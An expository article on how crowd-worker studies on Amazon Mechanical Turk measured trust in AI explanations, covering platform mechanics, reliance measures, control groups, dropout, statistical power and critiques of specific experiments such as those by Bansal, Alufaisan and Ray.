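# Measuring Trust in AI Explanations and Their Helpfulness with Crowd Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk

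## How explanation studies on Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, was an online marketplace where people did small tasks for small payments. For over a decade, researchers used it to test whether an AI's explanations help the people who read them. In a typical study, a worker read a hotel review, saw an AI's judgment of whether it was fake and an explanation of that judgment, and then judged the review themselves. The worker also rated how helpful the explanation was or how much they trusted the AI.

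Mechanical Turk launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). The site closed on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026).

### The marketplace

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a *requester* posted paid tasks, called *HITs* ("human intelligence tasks"), and *workers* did them. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a worker picked a HIT from a list, accepted it, finished it before a timer ran out and submitted the result. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay for it, or to reject it, and Amazon did not intervene in that decision. The requester could also pay a bonus.

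Many workers could do the same HIT. Amazon Mechanical Turk called each worker's completion an assignment, and the requester set the number of assignments and the reward. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* listed an additional fee of 20% of rewards and bonuses, plus another 20% of the reward for HITs with ten or more assignments. A lab that paid 100 workers $2 each for the same HIT therefore spent $280.

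When a requester rejected a worker's assignment, the worker lost the reward and their approval rate fell. This rate was the percentage of their submitted assignments that requesters had approved, and requesters used it to decide who could take a HIT. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) admitted only workers in the United States with at least 50 completed HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) also admitted only workers in the United States, and required a 97% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks.

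These filters, which MTurk called qualifications, were less strict than they appeared. According to Amazon's documentation page *QualificationRequirement*, MTurk assigned a 100% approval rate to any worker who had submitted fewer than 100 assignments. A worker with 60 approved HITs and several rejections could therefore have passed Lai and Tan's 99% threshold. The country filter used the location workers had entered when they opened their accounts. Requesters who wanted a stricter filter could write their own test and admit only workers who passed.

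Researchers had practical reasons to prefer Mechanical Turk to a laboratory. The platform advertised a "global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce", and experimenters could recruit from it on a scale that few laboratories could match. Bansal and colleagues, for example, ran their studies with 1,626 people. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) note in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* that the platform also let them pay participants without collecting bank details.

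The convenience of recruiting crowd workers shaped the research. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and the average experiment had about 309 participants. Such participants can judge whether a beer review is favourable, but they are less plausible substitutes for radiologists or loan officers, and they face no consequences if a hypothetical loan goes bad. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) warn in *Incentive-Tuning* that payment can replace the stakes of the decision as participants' main motive.

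### The explanations workers saw

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as information from an AI that gives insight into why it produced a certain answer. The definition doesn't specify what form an explanation should take, but a few forms recur.

The most common type of explanation is highlighting. Ray and colleagues worked with a system that answers questions about photographs. If it answers "car" when asked "what is in the image?", the explanation might highlight the wheels and the windshield. For text, Lai and Tan shaded the ten words in each hotel review that weighed most in their classifier's decision, with a note calling them "important words which machine learning classifiers use". The shading showed how much a word mattered but not whether it counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", since that would have revealed the AI's verdict.

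Another form of explanation shows the worker similar cases. Lai and Tan placed two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, under the review being judged. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had workers judge whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. Their example-based explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, and the worker had to work out what the plates had in common.

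The simplest rule-based explanations are if-then statements, such as "if the plate holds bacon and avocado, then it is high in fat". Buçinca and colleagues used a looser version, a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. If the list included bacon but the photograph showed beets, an attentive worker could see where the AI had gone wrong.

Some explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. Bansal and colleagues gave workers logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an argument of at most two sentences for the AI's recommended answer. They found no automatic method that wrote reasonable arguments, so one of the researchers wrote them with the help of a test-preparation book.

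Explanations written by people were not unusual. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 80 papers, lists eleven in which the researchers simulated the AI's output by hand, including Buçinca and colleagues' study with a food-judging AI. Simulation lets an experimenter decide exactly when the AI makes mistakes and what its explanations look like when it does. But the results may not carry over to explanations from a real system, which can be noisier and stranger than any a researcher would invent.

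### What the studies measured

A *helpfulness rating* is the worker's score for how much an explanation helped with the task. *Reported trust* is how much the worker says they trust the AI, usually on a 5- or 7-point scale. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, asked workers how strongly they agreed with the sentence "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Both measures record opinions, so a worker can give top marks on both even if the explanation didn't change any of their answers.

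*Reliance* is the worker's behaviour in response to the AI's answer. Researchers often measure it as the share of items on which the worker's final answer agrees with the AI's. If workers answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice, researchers can also count how often they switch answers. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust, an attitude, should be kept separate from reliance, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

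To judge whether reliance is any good, one needs to know when the AI was right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting its answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *Task accuracy* is simply the share of final answers that are correct, however the worker arrived at them. (Some studies replaced the real decision with a *proxy task*, such as guessing what the AI will answer. Accuracy on that task measures how well the worker can predict the AI.)

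An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A worker judges whether 20 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, seeing only the AI's verdict on each, then judges 20 equally hard ones with both the verdict and an explanation. The AI is right about 14 reviews in each set and wrong about 6. Because there are only two possible answers, a worker who rejects a wrong verdict gets the right answer.

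| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Reliance: verdicts accepted | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Right verdicts accepted | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Task accuracy | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The worker trusts the AI more and relies on it more, but makes worse decisions. Because of the explanation, the worker agrees with the AI in two cases where it is right and four where it is wrong. A researcher who measured only trust, or only how often the worker agreed with the AI, would report a success.

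Separating right advice from wrong advice can still overstate how well a worker uses it. Someone who would have called a review fake anyway counts as having relied on the AI appropriately when it also says fake, although the advice changed nothing. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore use a stricter measure, which includes only cases where the worker's first answer differs from the AI's. It measures how often workers who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often workers who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Workers must give that first answer before they see any advice, which is a large part of why 20 of the 22 studies have them answer in two steps.

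### A study, screen by screen

The HIT often did little more than link workers to a study hosted elsewhere. Shafti and colleagues, for example, built their experiment as a web page on their laboratory's own server, which workers reached through MTurk. On the first screens, workers read what the study was about and were asked for consent. Shafti and colleagues then asked about age, gender and education, followed by three questions about attitudes to AI.

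The main part of Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews is a good example of the next steps. A landing page explained the payment and showed sample reviews. To continue, workers then had to correctly label at least four of six practice reviews as positive or negative. For the harder logic questions, they had to answer both screening questions correctly, and only 35% of recruits passed and finished the study. Lai and Tan used practice to teach workers, showing them three reviews and revealing the right answer after each guess.

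Next, the software randomly assigned each worker to one version of the study, called a *condition*, and displayed its instructions. One group worked without any AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which is the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. Other groups saw both of these plus an explanation, and the kind of explanation differed by group.

The task screen showed a review on the left and "positive" and "negative" buttons on the right. The AI, which the researchers had named Marvin, appeared over the button it recommended, with its confidence underneath. In the explanation conditions, highlights in the review matched the colour of the button they supported. The worker clicked a button, learned at once whether the answer was correct, and moved on to the next of 50 reviews.

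Shafti and colleagues had workers predict students' exam grades in two steps. Workers first entered a grade, then saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation in some conditions, and could revise their grade. The researchers used the difference between the two grades to measure trust. In the terms defined above, this measures reliance, because it is based on what workers did rather than on what they said about their attitudes.

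Workers then gave their ratings. Bansal and colleagues collected these in a survey after the last review, which asked whether the AI's assistance had helped, whether the explanations in particular had helped, and how the worker had used them. Most studies also checked that workers were paying attention. Buçinca and colleagues asked common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?" and excluded 17 of 200 participants from one experiment because of their answers. Bansal and colleagues instead excluded workers who typically took less than two seconds per review or gave every review the same label.

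Workers knew the payment terms from the start and were paid at the end. Bansal and colleagues paid 50 cents for taking part, 5 cents for each correct answer and 25 cents for the survey. Workers who got more than 90% right earned another 50 cents, and those above 95% earned a dollar instead. The AI was right on only 84% of the reviews, so copying it could not earn either of these bonuses. The average worker spent 13 minutes and earned $3.35. Kaur and colleagues found that 47 of the 88 papers in their review that described the parts of a payment scheme combined base pay with a bonus. Many of the others paid a flat sum, which gives workers no financial reason to do more than agree with the AI.

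### Four choices in the design

Two studies can both use nearly all of these screens and still support quite different conclusions. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their participants, procedures, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. Four details matter most for interpreting a study's results.

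Studies differed in how they assigned workers to conditions. Bansal and colleagues used a *between-group design*, in which they gave each worker one condition and compared different workers. Buçinca and colleagues used a *within-worker design*, in which they showed each worker rules in one half of the session and similar examples in the other, in random order, and compared each worker's results between the two halves.

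The baseline matters as much, because workers who see an AI's answer and an explanation may do better than workers who see nothing solely because of the answer. Both of those studies therefore included a group that received the AI's recommendation without an explanation. Ray and colleagues had workers play a guessing game with the AI, first without explanations and then with them. The workers' scores in the first block of games served as an *own-group baseline*.

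Researchers also differ in when they ask for ratings. Ray and colleagues asked players to rate the explanations after each round, before anyone knew whether the game was won. In the review study by Bansal and colleagues, workers gave their ratings after 50 items, having seen their own accuracy on screen throughout.

The last choice is how many people judge each item, which on MTurk could be as simple as setting the number of assignments. Lai and Tan had five workers judge each review in each condition. Ray and colleagues had three independent workers rate how correct each explanation was, but took the helpfulness ratings from the people playing the game. If only one person rates an explanation, a low score may mean that the explanation was poor or that the rater was strict, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

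## Experiments that compare separate groups of workers

Suppose one group of workers in a between-group study judges hotel reviews with explanations and gets 75% right, while another group judges them without explanations and gets 70% right. The explanations may have caused the difference, or the first group may already have been better at judging hotel reviews.

Random assignment is the standard way to make groups of workers comparable. Workers differ in skill, patience, age and command of English, and no questionnaire captures every difference that matters. Assigning workers to conditions at random spreads all these traits roughly evenly across the groups, whether or not anyone has measured them. Some imbalance remains, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and a significance test accounts for how large a difference chance alone could produce. Random assignment does not, however, make crowd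 workers more similar to specialists such as radiologists.

### One HIT or several

Researchers on MTurk could form the groups in two ways. They could post a single HIT and have software randomly assign each arriving worker to a condition, or they could post a separate HIT for each condition, one after another. Separate HITs needed no programming and still showed each worker only one condition, but they did not assign workers at random. Which workers saw a condition depended on the day, the hour and who was looking for work at the time.

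How much this matters depends on how much the crowd changes. For *Turking overtime*, Arechar, Kraft-Todd and Rand (2017) recruited 2,336 workers at different times of the day and week. Those who took part at night or at weekends had less experience of online studies. Weekend workers were also less reflective, and night workers less conscientious and more neurotic. But the workers' decisions in games about generosity, punishment and patience did not differ by time or day. *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* likewise found no significant demographic differences by posting time. So the bias may often be small, but a researcher who posts separate HITs cannot tell whether it was small in their own study. Ratings can also drift from day to day even if the workers' demographics stay the same.

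The order of posting also affects who ends up in each group. Arechar and colleagues found that people who joined their study early were more experienced, reflective and agreeable than those who joined later. If a researcher posts three HITs in turn and bars anyone from taking part twice, the first HIT recruits many of the most eager workers, leaving fewer of them for the last. Posting all three at once doesn't help much, because workers then choose which one to do.

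Two batches of workers can differ noticeably even in a careful project. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot of their beer-review task, workers without AI help got 87% right. In the main study, the unassisted group got 82%, though the reviews may also have differed because the researchers chose the final 50 after the pilot. Workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%. The AI therefore added seven points over the main study's unassisted group, but would seem to have added only two if compared with the pilot group.

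A study that has to run over several days can still avoid the problem if the software assigns workers to conditions at random within each day, so that every condition includes workers from every day.

### The robot that folded a shirt inside out

In *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, a small study with separate cohorts, Taschdjian (2020) asked MTurk workers to imagine a clothes-folding robot that had folded a shirt inside out, presumably because it couldn't see the label. Workers chose the best of three explanations, then rated how well it explained the error on a 5-point scale. They earned 45 cents for about five minutes' work.

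The study compared three types of explanation. A contrastive explanation pointed out that the owner's other shirts had a label inside the collar and this one didn't. A causal explanation said that the robot saw no label and so couldn't tell which side was out. An example-based explanation said that the last three shirts had labels inside the collar. Each type came as text, as simple images and as a chart. Taschdjian ran the study in three phases, one for each type, and workers in each phase saw only that type, in all three formats.

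| Cohort | Chose text | Chose images | Chose chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 25 | 12 | 4 | 41 |
| Causal | 16 | 11 | 13 | 40 |
| Example | 21 | 11 | 9 | 41 |

These counts add up to 122, a minor discrepancy with the 120 participants, 40 in each cohort, that the paper reports. The larger problem is that each cohort saw a different type of explanation. Everyone in the first phase saw contrastive explanations and nobody in the other phases did, so no analysis can separate the effect of the type from the effect of the phase. Taschdjian calls the design "semi-random" and notes that some workers did not seem fluent in English. If one phase attracted more of those workers, fewer people in it would have chosen text, whatever type of explanation they saw.

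Taschdjian concludes that participants clearly preferred text, especially contrastive text. The data support the general preference for text reasonably well. Each worker compared all three formats, and 62 of the 122 choices went to text, where an even split would give about 41. (The formats always appeared in the same order, so text's position on the screen may have helped.) The data do not show a preference for contrastive text, because no worker compared a contrastive explanation with a causal one. The 25 choices in the top row mean that workers offered a contrastive explanation in three formats usually chose the written one. Even if the cohorts had been random groups, chance could easily explain why the share choosing text varied from 40% to 61% (a chi-square test on these counts gives p of about 0.17).

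Random assignment would have cost nothing extra here. A single link could have sent each of the same 120 workers to one of the three forms at random. The 5-point ratings would then have allowed a fair comparison of the types.

### Workers who come back and workers who leave

A worker who takes part twice has already practised the task by the second condition, and may remember the explanations and may have guessed what the researcher is testing. An analysis that assumes each session comes from a different person also counts them as two people.

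Running a study as a single HIT prevented most repeat participation, because MTurk let each worker complete only one assignment per HIT. If the study was divided into separate HITs, a worker could accept several of them. The surcharge on HITs with ten or more assignments gave requesters a reason to divide studies this way, into HITs of nine assignments. Requesters could prevent repeat participation by giving everyone who had taken part a qualification and excluding workers with that qualification from later HITs, or by checking worker IDs on the study's own website. Taschdjian allowed each worker to take part only once. So did *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), which studied how people use AI predictions about reoffending and professions.

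Workers also took part in studies run by different laboratories. Johnson and Ryan (2018), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Can Provide Consistent and Economically Meaningful Data*, analysed people who had joined at least two of eleven experiments on the platform. A requester could do little about experience gained elsewhere. Random assignment at least spreads experienced workers across the conditions, so their experience does not favour one group over another.

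Dropout is harder to deal with, because it happens after random assignment. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of participants quit some standard psychology experiments before the end, and that the rate differed between conditions. They then deliberately produced absurd results, including one in which imagining applying eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, explains that participants had to write about either eyeliner or aftershave, and many quit when they saw the task. Women made up 43% of those who finished the eyeliner version, against 30% for aftershave, which made the eyeliner group lighter because women weigh less on average.

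In another experiment, the researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked again. Nobody left the group that wrote nothing, but 36% of the writing group left, and most of those who left opposed gun control. Their departure made it seem that explaining one's view increased support for gun control.

Studies of AI explanations run the same risk, because explanations give workers more to read for the same pay. In Liu and colleagues' study, workers with interactive explanations took 12 minutes and the others took 7. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 workers each contain 50 careful workers, who judge 80% of reviews correctly, and 50 hurried ones, who judge 60% correctly. The explanations don't change anyone's answers. Everyone in the group without explanations finishes, but 30 people in the other group get tired of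 reading and quit.

| | No explanations | Explanations: 30 hurried workers quit | Explanations: 30 careful workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful workers who finish | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Hurried workers who finish | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 74.3% | 65.7% |

When the hurried workers leave, the average becomes (50 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 70, or 74.3%, and useless explanations seem to raise it by more than four points. When the careful workers leave instead, the same explanations seem to lower it. Dropout can also shift ratings, because workers who find explanations tedious are the most likely to leave before rating them.

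Careful workers are sometimes the ones who quit. Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, repeated an MTurk experiment in which one group wrote about times when resources were scarce and the other wrote about things they had done that week. More people dropped out of the scarcity group. Among those who stayed, 23.4% gave careless or senseless written answers, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Joe and Leif guessed that honest participants found the scarcity question hard and left, while dishonest ones typed anything and carried on. The careless workers' scores were enough to produce the effect that the original experiment had reported. The original experimenters replied that poor answers had been equally common in both groups in their data.

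Dropout has partial remedies. Zhou and Fishbach halved it by telling people how important it was to finish and having them type a promise to answer open-ended questions. In a new study of 2,101 people, Joe and Leif gave half of them a tedious vowel-counting task before randomly assigning them to conditions. This greatly reduced dropout, but the scarcity group still lost many more people than the other group. Bansal and colleagues screened workers before assignment, so those who failed could not unbalance the conditions. With or without these measures, researchers can report how many people started and finished in each condition.

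### What each control group isolates

Even when the groups are perfectly matched, the choice of control group determines which effect the experiment measures. Three kinds of control group are useful in explanation studies: workers with no AI, workers who see only the AI's answer, and workers who see the answer with a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. If the real explanation highlights words in a text, for example, the placebo might highlight words at random. Here is how the results might look, again with invented numbers.

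| Group | Accuracy | What the gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | |
| AI's answer | 70% | The advice |
| AI's answer and a placebo explanation | 71% | Having something that looks like an explanation |
| AI's answer and a real explanation | 73% | The content of the explanation |

A researcher with only the first and last groups would report that explainable AI adds 13 points, but 10 of those come from the advice and only 2 from the explanation's content. The placebo matters most when the outcome is trust, because people may trust a system that appears to give reasons, whether or not the reasons are good.

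The choice among these controls depends on the study's question. Liu and colleagues compared interactive explanations with static ones and had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so their results cannot show what explanations add to the answer alone. Researchers have since used both simpler controls with professionals. In a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. One group had no help, another saw a language model's diagnosis without an explanation, and two more saw a diagnosis with explanations in different formats.

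*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why the answer-only control is needed. The researchers paid 300 MTurk workers $4 each to make 50 predictions about real people. Half the workers predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 workers had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations were if-then rules called *anchors*. An anchor lists a few facts about the person that are enough to determine the AI's prediction, even if the other facts change.

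On the income task, workers given the AI's prediction with an explanation and workers given only the prediction both did significantly better than workers with no AI. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. The AI was correct about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending, and only 14 of the 200 workers who had its help did better than the AI. Workers followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but explanations did not significantly change that. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only groups, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

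### When the AI is no better than the worker

Bansal and colleagues noticed another way a study can make explanations look more helpful than they are. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, for instance, workers alone got 51% right and the AI got 87%. Workers with the AI's help got about 75% right, a large improvement, but they would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers.

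A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *a* the share of right answers that the worker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the worker accepts. With two possible answers, the worker's accuracy is

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

A worker who accepts everything has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores *p*. If *p* is 87% and people alone score 51%, anything that persuades them to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can pass the test by being convincing, even if it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

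To remove this advantage, the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to that of unassisted workers, who in pilots had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law school logic questions. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, and it got 65% of the 20 logic questions right. The match was not exact, since unassisted workers scored lower in the main study than in the pilots, but copying the AI was no longer a good strategy. The bonuses also discouraged copying. On the logic questions, workers earned 30 cents for each correct answer, plus $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85%. A worker who copied every AI answer would have earned the $2 bonus but missed the $3 one.

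Besides the unassisted group, the study had a control group that saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This is a more demanding baseline than the recommendation alone, because confidence already gives workers a hint about when the AI may be wrong. The remaining groups saw the same things plus an explanation:

- The single-sided version explained only the answer the AI recommended.
- The two-sided version also gave the case for the AI's second choice.
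- The adaptive version gave both sides when the AI's confidence was low, and one side otherwise.

For the reviews, the highlights came from LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to the AI's answer. Another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand.

Each condition ended up with about 100 workers. On the review tasks, between 93 and 101 per condition remained after the researchers removed careless ones. For the logic task, the paper reports 508 participants, of whom 35% passed the screening and finished. That would leave only 178 workers, far too few for groups of 100, so 508 is probably the number who finished.

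In every condition with an AI, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. On the beer reviews, workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for unassisted workers. On the other two tasks, the same help raised accuracy by a relative 2.2% and 20.1% over unassisted workers. Explanations did not measurably raise accuracy further. Workers who saw single-sided explanations averaged 88% on the beer reviews, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the confidence-only group's on any task (p = 0.24, 0.22 and 0.64).

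On the beer reviews and the logic questions, single-sided explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, workers with single-sided explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. One worker wrote that they had stopped listening to the AI after it led them to two wrong answers. People who use AI outside an experiment seldom get feedback as promptly as these workers did, so their over-reliance may well last longer.

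These results about wrong advice rest on very few items. An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews is wrong on eight, and on the logic test it was wrong on seven of 20. Every worker on a given task saw the same items, so recruiting more workers would have measured the response to those mistakes more precisely but would not have shown whether workers respond the same way to different mistakes. The difference between beer and books could come from the particular errors as easily as from the tasks themselves.

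When the AI's confidence was low, workers shown adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than workers shown single-sided ones, as the designers had hoped. But rejecting a doubtful answer does not tell a worker the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve. The hand-picked highlights did not improve accuracy either, although workers liked them more. On the beer reviews, 53% of workers found them useful, compared with 38% for the program's highlights. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and did not test its significance.

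Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that explanations increase agreement with the AI, which seems to conflict with these results. However, the studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, and Alufaisan and colleagues had half as many workers in each group, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. A later experiment, with medical students rather than crowd workers, supports Bansal and colleagues' findings. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

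If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, explanations with effects of that size would change overall accuracy by 4.3*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*) points, which is a gain whenever *p* is above about 52%. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, they would add nearly three points. This assumes that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however accurate the AI is. That is doubtful, since people notice when an adviser keeps getting things wrong. Still, two sound experiments could find opposite effects from the same explanations just because their AIs differed in accuracy.

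### How many workers a comparison needs

A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the groups were too small to reveal one. The usual formula for the number of workers needed in each of two groups is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The effect size *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of workers' scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a gain of two points is *d* = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, and a gain of five points is *d* = 0.5, or medium.

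The other numbers in the formula depend on how often a researcher is willing to find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Half of all experiments would miss a true difference of exactly that size. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it, called *power*, rises to 80%. So *d* must equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives the formula.

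For *d* = 0.2, *n* is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 workers in each group. For *d* = 0.5, it is 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, which rounds up to 63. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of workers needed. Solving the same formula for *d* gives the smallest effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting between two of its groups.

| Study | Workers per group | Smallest *d* detectable with 80% power |
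|---|---|---|
| Taschdjian | about 40 | 0.63 |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | 50 | 0.56 |
| Bansal and colleagues | about 100 | 0.40 |
| Liu and colleagues | 216 | 0.27 |

None of these studies had as many as 392 workers per group. An experiment with 100 workers per group has about a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and one with 50 per group has a 17% chance. These studies were not unusually small, since the average experiment in Raees and Papangelis's review would have had about 103 people per group if it had three groups.

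Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result. That is fair for the medium effects they had planned for, at least when they combined their two tasks, which gave them 100 workers in each AI condition, but it is less convincing for small effects. Scores in their unassisted reoffending group had a standard deviation of about nine points, so comparing two groups of 50 workers would reliably detect only gains of about five points or more. They would probably have missed a gain of two or three points from an explanation.

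The null result on beer reviews is stronger than the table suggests. Scores there had a standard deviation of only five or six points, so an effect of 0.4 standard deviations is about two percentage points. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 points worse with explanations to half a point better, which almost rules out a worthwhile benefit. The result on the logic task is less conclusive because each worker answered only 20 questions, which makes individual scores noisier.

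Studies with more conditions need even more workers per group. A researcher who makes five comparisons at the 5% level has a good chance of at least one false positive. Bansal and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each test has to meet a 1% threshold, so the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.58 and the number of workers needed to detect an effect of 0.2 rises from 392 to about 585 per group.

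Money was the main obstacle to larger studies. A study with three groups of 392 needs 1,176 workers. At the $4 per worker that Alufaisan and colleagues paid, plus MTurk's 40% fee, it would have cost about $6,590, compared with $1,680 for their 300 workers.

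## Experiments that test the same workers with and without explanations

Researchers can test each worker with and without explanations, then subtract one score from the other. This cancels out any trait that stays constant during the study, such as the worker's skill at spotting fake hotel reviews. Within-worker designs also need fewer participants, because every worker supplies data for both conditions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that about 30% of the papers it covered used a within-worker design, usually with fewer participants than the between-group studies.

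When the same workers are tested with and without explanations, researchers worry less about differences between people. But the two tests happen at different times, so researchers worry more about changes during the study, such as workers improving with practice or getting tired.

### The image-guessing game

Ray and colleagues based their study on a version of Twenty Questions. The computer shows the player a set of similar photographs and secretly picks one. The player types questions about it, an AI answers them, and the player guesses which photograph it is. The AI is often wrong, so the player has to decide which answers to believe. If the AI answers "5" to "How many people?", the obvious choice is the photograph with five people. But an explanation might show that the AI also mistakenly counts five people in another photograph, so the player knows to ask something else. Players start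 with 10 points, lose one for each question and score zero if they guess wrong.

In a first experiment, about 60 people in six teams chose whether to see explanations, which used two extra points per question. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they used at least one explanation and 28% of the 49 games in which they used none (p = 0.019). Practice may explain part of this difference. Players used explanations in 61% of the first 103 games and 91% of the last 103, so about 40 of the 49 games without explanations fell in the first half, when players had the least practice. Better players may also have asked for explanations more often.

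The second experiment took the choice away from the players. On MTurk, 69 workers played 1,469 games with five photographs each. The researchers randomly assigned types of explanation to groups of workers, and each worker saw only one type:

- Highlights marked the regions and objects in each photograph that weighed most in the AI's answer.
- Related questions showed how the AI answered five questions similar in meaning to the player's own, so that the player could check whether the answers fitted together.
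- A third group saw both.
- A fourth group never saw any explanations.

Workers had to complete at least four sessions of five games each. In the three groups with explanations, workers saw explanations in the second and fourth sessions but not in the first and third. Ray and colleagues call the win rate in the first session the "group baseline".

### Three ways to calculate the gain

The researchers report these win rates, in percent.

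| Workers | With explanations (sessions 2 and 4) | First session | All sessions without explanations (1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 66.67 | 62.10 | 64.92 |
| Related questions | 71.48 | 65.45 | 64.54 |
| Both | 69.03 | 63.75 | 63.25 |
| All who saw explanations | 69.29 | 63.85 | 64.30 |
| The same, plus those who never did | | 61.15 | 61.85 |

Ray and colleagues give the overall gain as 8.14 percentage points, which is 69.29 minus 61.15. The 61.15% is the first-session win rate of the whole sample, including the workers who never saw an explanation, and those workers started out worse than the others. If they made up a quarter of the sample, they won about 53% of their first five games, compared with about 64% for everyone else. Chance could produce such a gap between groups this small, but explanations could not, since nobody had seen any yet. The gap accounts for 2.70 of the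 8.14 points, or a third of the reported gain.

Comparing workers only with themselves gives smaller numbers.

| Workers | Gain over everyone's first session | Gain over own first session | Gain over all own sessions without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 5.52 | 4.57 | 1.75 |
| Related questions | 10.33 | 6.03 | 6.94 |
| Both | 7.88 | 5.28 | 5.78 |
| All who saw explanations | 8.14 | 5.44 | 4.99 |

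The pooled baseline in the first column is less noisy than a single group's baseline because it draws on more games. It would be a reasonable estimate of how untrained workers play if the groups were alike, but they weren't. Comparing a group's later results with the pooled baseline therefore mixes the effect of explanations with the difference between two sets of people, which a within-worker design is supposed to prevent.

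A worker's first session is the only baseline that explanations cannot have affected, since it came before the worker saw any. It also came before workers had practiced, so the 5.44 points include whatever they learned by playing. The last column uses twice as many games, spread over more of the study, so practice distorts it less. However, workers saw explanations in the second session and may have learned something from them that still helped in the third.

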